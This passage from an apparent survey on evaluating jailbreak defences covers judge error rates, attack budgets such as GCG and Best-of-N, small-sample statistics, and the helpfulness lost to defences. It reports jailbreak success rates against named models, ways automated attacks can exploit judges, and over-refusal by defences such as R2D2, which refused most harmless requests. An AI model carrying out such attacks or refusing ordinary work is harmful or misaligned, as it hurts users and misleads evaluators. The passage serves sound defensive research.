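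The errors stop cancelling when a defence makes real successes rare. If $p$ is the true success rate, $r$ the share of real successes that the judge detects and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes, then

$$\text{measured rate} = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

For JailbreakBench's judge on the harder collection, $r$ is about 0.75 and $f$ about 0.12, so a true rate of 2% would appear as 13%. With JADES it would appear as nearly 6%, almost three times the true rate. Plain refusals are easier to judge, so the error should be smaller for a model that refuses clearly and larger for a defence such as circuit breakers, which often makes the model produce broken text.

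Mu's ranking of the judges also warrants some caution. JADES's developers made the first collection, and the developers of JailMeter, another of the six judges, made the second, so each collection may reflect its makers' idea of success. JADES did best on both, so favouritism is a less likely explanation for its top rank. All the replies came from models released in 2024 or earlier.

A judge's false positives add up when an attack is tried many times. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, then with 100 attempts per request the attack will appear to succeed on about 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. An automated attack that uses the judge's scores to improve its prompts may also find prompts whose harmless replies the judge marks as harmful. Requiring several judges to agree, as Struppek and colleagues did,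 reduces these false positives but doesn't help when the judges share a weakness.

A judge's verdict can also depend on what it is given besides the reply. Hong and colleagues ran HarmBench's classifier twice on saved replies to an attack that rewrites requests as role descriptions. The classifier marked 83% to 94% of the replies as harmful when given the attacker's full prompt as the description of the forbidden behaviour, but only 3% to 18% when given the original request. Another judge, given only the reply, marked 27% to 61%. No human labels exist for these replies, so nobody knows which range is most accurate.

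Such differences can reverse a conclusion about a defence. RPO, an optimised safety prompt, raised attack success by 3.2 percentage points when measured by Hong and colleagues' main judge, but lowered it by 2.0 points when measured by a check for refusal phrases.

### Unequal effort

In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and counted 20 that measured attacks by success rate alone, without measuring the resources an attack uses. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, an attack that hides the request in a programming task used about 900 tokens and succeeded 57.5% of the time, while one that searches at length for a better prompt used about 444,000 tokens and succeeded 97.0% of the time. A developer who tried only the first attack would miss many requests that a patient attacker could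 get the model to answer.

The number of attempts an attacker makes matters as much as the resources each one takes. Suppose two models each give a harmful reply in 5% of attempts. In the first, one request in twenty always works and the others never do, so trying each request ten times still succeeds on only 5% of them. In the second, every request works 5% of the time, so ten tries succeed at least once on about 40% of them. *MixAT* describes a related effect in its defended Llama3-8B model, which the researchers sampled ten times per prompt. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random, hardly changed the average success rate but made at least one harmful reply among the ten more likely.

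Xu and colleagues propose using the standard deviation of an attack's success to measure how consistently it works. The attack with the highest average success rate in their tests, at 66.6%, was also the least consistent. An attack that never works counts as perfectly consistent, as does one that always works, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

*AdversariaLLM* (Beyer et al., 2025) provides software that records how many times an attack runs the model, how long it takes, and how much computation it uses. The software counts the resources used to find a prompt separately from those used to sample replies to it, which shows differences between attacks that a single total would hide. For example, GCG uses a lot of computation to find a string and may then need few replies, while Best-of-N, which garbles a request at random until one version works, uses almost none to find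 a prompt but needs many replies.

Software errors can also make a model look safer than it is. GCG searches over tokens, but a customer can type only text, and typing can't produce some token sequences. Older programs check the added string on its own, so they miss cases where its first token would merge with the end of the request. In 3,000 runs of GCG, the new software rejected 2% more candidates than older programs did, and this affected 94% of the runs. Together with other corrections to token handling, this raised GCG's measured success rate by up to 28% on the same models and requests.

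Other settings that researchers rarely mention can have similar effects. Hong and colleagues changed only the helper model that one attack uses to write its prompts, and the attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 27% to 61%. *MixAT*'s main results are for models compressed to save memory. The union success rate against its defended Zephyr-7B was 15% with compression and 22.5% when the model was trained and run without it.

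### Small tests and chance

The rates in *MixAT* move in steps of 2.5 percentage points because its main tests use 40 harmful requests. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent requests succeeds, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 15% of 40 requests, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85 / 40}$, or 5.6 percentage points. The usual margin of about two standard errors is 11 points either way. To reduce that margin to 3 points, the researchers would need about 540 requests.

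The MixAT paper also reports a larger test, which left out GCG because running it would have taken six days on one processor for each model. On the original 40 requests, the other five methods never succeeded against MixAT. On 240 requests, at least one of the five succeeded for 6.7% of them. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would score 0% on 40 randomly chosen requests about one time in sixteen, so the first result was slightly lucky but plausible.

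The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of requests. Attack results also vary by chance from run to run, as PAIR's did in *MixAT*'s three runs against one CAT model, where the union rates were 70%, 40% and 55%. More requests would make such swings smaller, but a researcher can detect them only by repeating the attacks. Results varied much less for the undefended model, where nearly every request worked, and for the model trained with MixAT, where few did. Chance therefore matters most for defences of moderate strength, which are already the hardest to rank.

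### Which attacks and requests to include

The inpainting attack showed how much one more attack can raise a union rate. But with an average, adding attacks that a defence handles well makes the defence look better. Xu and colleagues measured the share of each attack's successes that a defence prevented. For circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, this share averaged 77% over 13 attacks but was only 24% for ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to a request over several turns.

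Measured success rates also depend on which requests are tested. Hong and colleagues used 100 harmful requests, half chosen because models often answered them and half because models rarely did. This mix makes the effects of both attacks and defences easier to see, but the success rates don't estimate how often real harmful requests would work.

Public tests also lose value if developers train on them, knowingly or not. Newer models do far better than older ones on HarmBench, whose requests have been public since early 2024. Xu and colleagues ran two further experiments to see whether exposure to the test could explain the improvement, and concluded that it could not be the only reason.

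### Counting the cost in helpfulness

A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so a success rate means little without a measure of how much helpfulness the defence removed. Existing tests measure different kinds of loss. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and the score is the share the model doesn't refuse. MT-Bench uses a judge model to rate the quality of open-ended answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. *MixAT* includes all three, and the table shows them beside the union rate. Higher is better in every column except the last.

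| Model and training | XSTest | MT-Bench | MMLU | Union success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, none added | 98.8 | 61.4 | 56.2 | 100% |
| R2D2 | 33.6 | 50.2 | 56.1 | 77.5% |
| CAT | 50.8 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 70% |
| Rewordings only | 94.0 | 54.1 | 56.4 | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 74.0 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 15% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 7.5% |
| Llama3-8B, none added | 98.0 | 73.3 | 60.8 | 90% |
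| CAT | 48.4 | 65.7 | 58.0 | 82.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 63.6 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 40% |
| MixAT | 40.0 | 55.6 | 59.1 | 25% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 47.6 | 55.2 | 58.5 | 15% |

The defences seem to barely lower MMLU scores, but the other columns show large losses. R2D2 refused about two-thirds of the harmless requests, and attackers could still get it to comply with 77.5% of the harmful ones, so refusing more does not guarantee protection. MixAT was safer and more helpful than R2D2 on Zephyr-7B. On Llama3-8B, though, it answered only 40% of the harmless requests, and its chat quality fell by nearly 18 points. Latent adversarial training left Llama3-8B much more helpful than MixAT did, but easier to attack, and we can't tell from the table alone which defence is better.

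Over-refusal also varies randomly between training runs. *MixAT*'s developers trained Zephyr-7B three times with different random seeds. All three models had a union rate of 12.5% in a test with fewer attacks, but their XSTest scores were 62.8, 74.0 and 88.4. The 74.0 in the table is a poor guide to what another developer would get from the same method. Training on questions similar to those in the test can also make scores misleading. Zou and colleagues included borderline harmless requests when training circuit breakers, which should improve the models' scores on tests like XSTest more than their general helpfulness.

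Counting refusals does not show whether the models that still answer are doing what the user asked. Hong and colleagues tested a defence that guesses the original prompt from the model's reply and answers the guessed prompt. On the models they accessed online, it raised refusals of harmless open-ended requests by only 2.6 percentage points, but on one test it cut the share of users' instructions that the models followed by 51.9 points. Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage. SmoothLLM, which garbles several copies of a prompt and compares the replies, slightly raised the open models' multiple-choice accuracy but lowered their instruction-following scores by 13 to 14 points.

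Attack success rates alone can be misleading because they don't measure how much a defence reduces helpfulness. The strongest filter in the study, which checks replies for forbidden phrases, cut attack success on the online models from 26.5% to 2.7%, the best result of any defence tested on them. But it also lowered their multiple-choice accuracy from 89.2% to under 29%, which makes it impractical to deploy. Niloy and Rahaman found that reminding a model of its rules in the system prompt worked best of the four defences they tried, but they did not measure how many harmless requests it made the model refuse.

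Training at the large companies seems to reduce helpfulness much less. GPT-5-Mini's chat quality fell only slightly after training on IH-Challenge, and OpenAI reports no loss of capability from training against GPT-Red. In both cases the training rewarded the model for finishing harmless tasks as well as for resisting attacks, whereas R2D2 and CAT mostly teach a fixed refusal. This may explain part of the difference, but so may the size of the models and how much other training they receive. The developer also chose the tests. Refusal rates on real traffic, such as the 0.05% for Anthropic's newer classifiers, are not comparable with XSTest scores, because XSTest consists entirely of requests that resemble attacks and most real requests look nothing like them.

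### What a fair test would contain

A fair test would keep whole kinds of attack out of the defence's training, not just particular prompts. Ideally, an independent tester would choose these kinds after the developer had finished, and would include combinations of known attacks and conversations over several turns. Repeating the test with different kinds left out would show whether a good result depended on one easy choice. The tester would use several hundred requests, run the attacks more than once, and publish the result for each request. When a new attack appeared, others could then recalculate the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds.

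The tester would state a budget for each attack and report success rates at several points along it. A developer could then see whether a defence fails on the first attempt or the thousandth. At least one attacker would know how the defence works and have time to adapt to it. People would also check a sample of the judge's verdicts on the defended model's replies, since a judge that works well on an undefended model can be badly wrong once successful attacks are rare.

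Existing tools already cover parts of this. Hong and colleagues' platform records the full set-up behind each result but handles only single-turn attacks. Beyer and colleagues compared their toolkit with four others and found that only theirs measured over-refusal. Hu and colleagues used the toolkit's versions of the attacks to test distributional adversarial training, so other teams can repeat those tests with the same code. The toolkit cannot yet test defences outside the model, such as SmoothLLM, and works mainly with downloadable models.

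The hardest part is comparing defences at equal helpfulness, because each method has its own balance between safety and refusal. *MixAT* describes one way to adjust that balance after training. Its developers store the change that training makes to the weights separately from the original model, so they can multiply it by any factor. A factor of 0 restores the original model, and 1 gives the defence as trained. They tried factors up to 1.5 on MixAT and CAT. As the factor rose, attacks succeeded less often and the models became less useful. Above 1, the models began to refuse far too many harmless requests. MixAT gained protection faster than CAT and was about as useful or more useful at every setting. A tester could adjust each defence until the model answered, for example, 90% of a fresh set of harmless requests, then compare how many harmful requests the attacks could get each model to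 answer.
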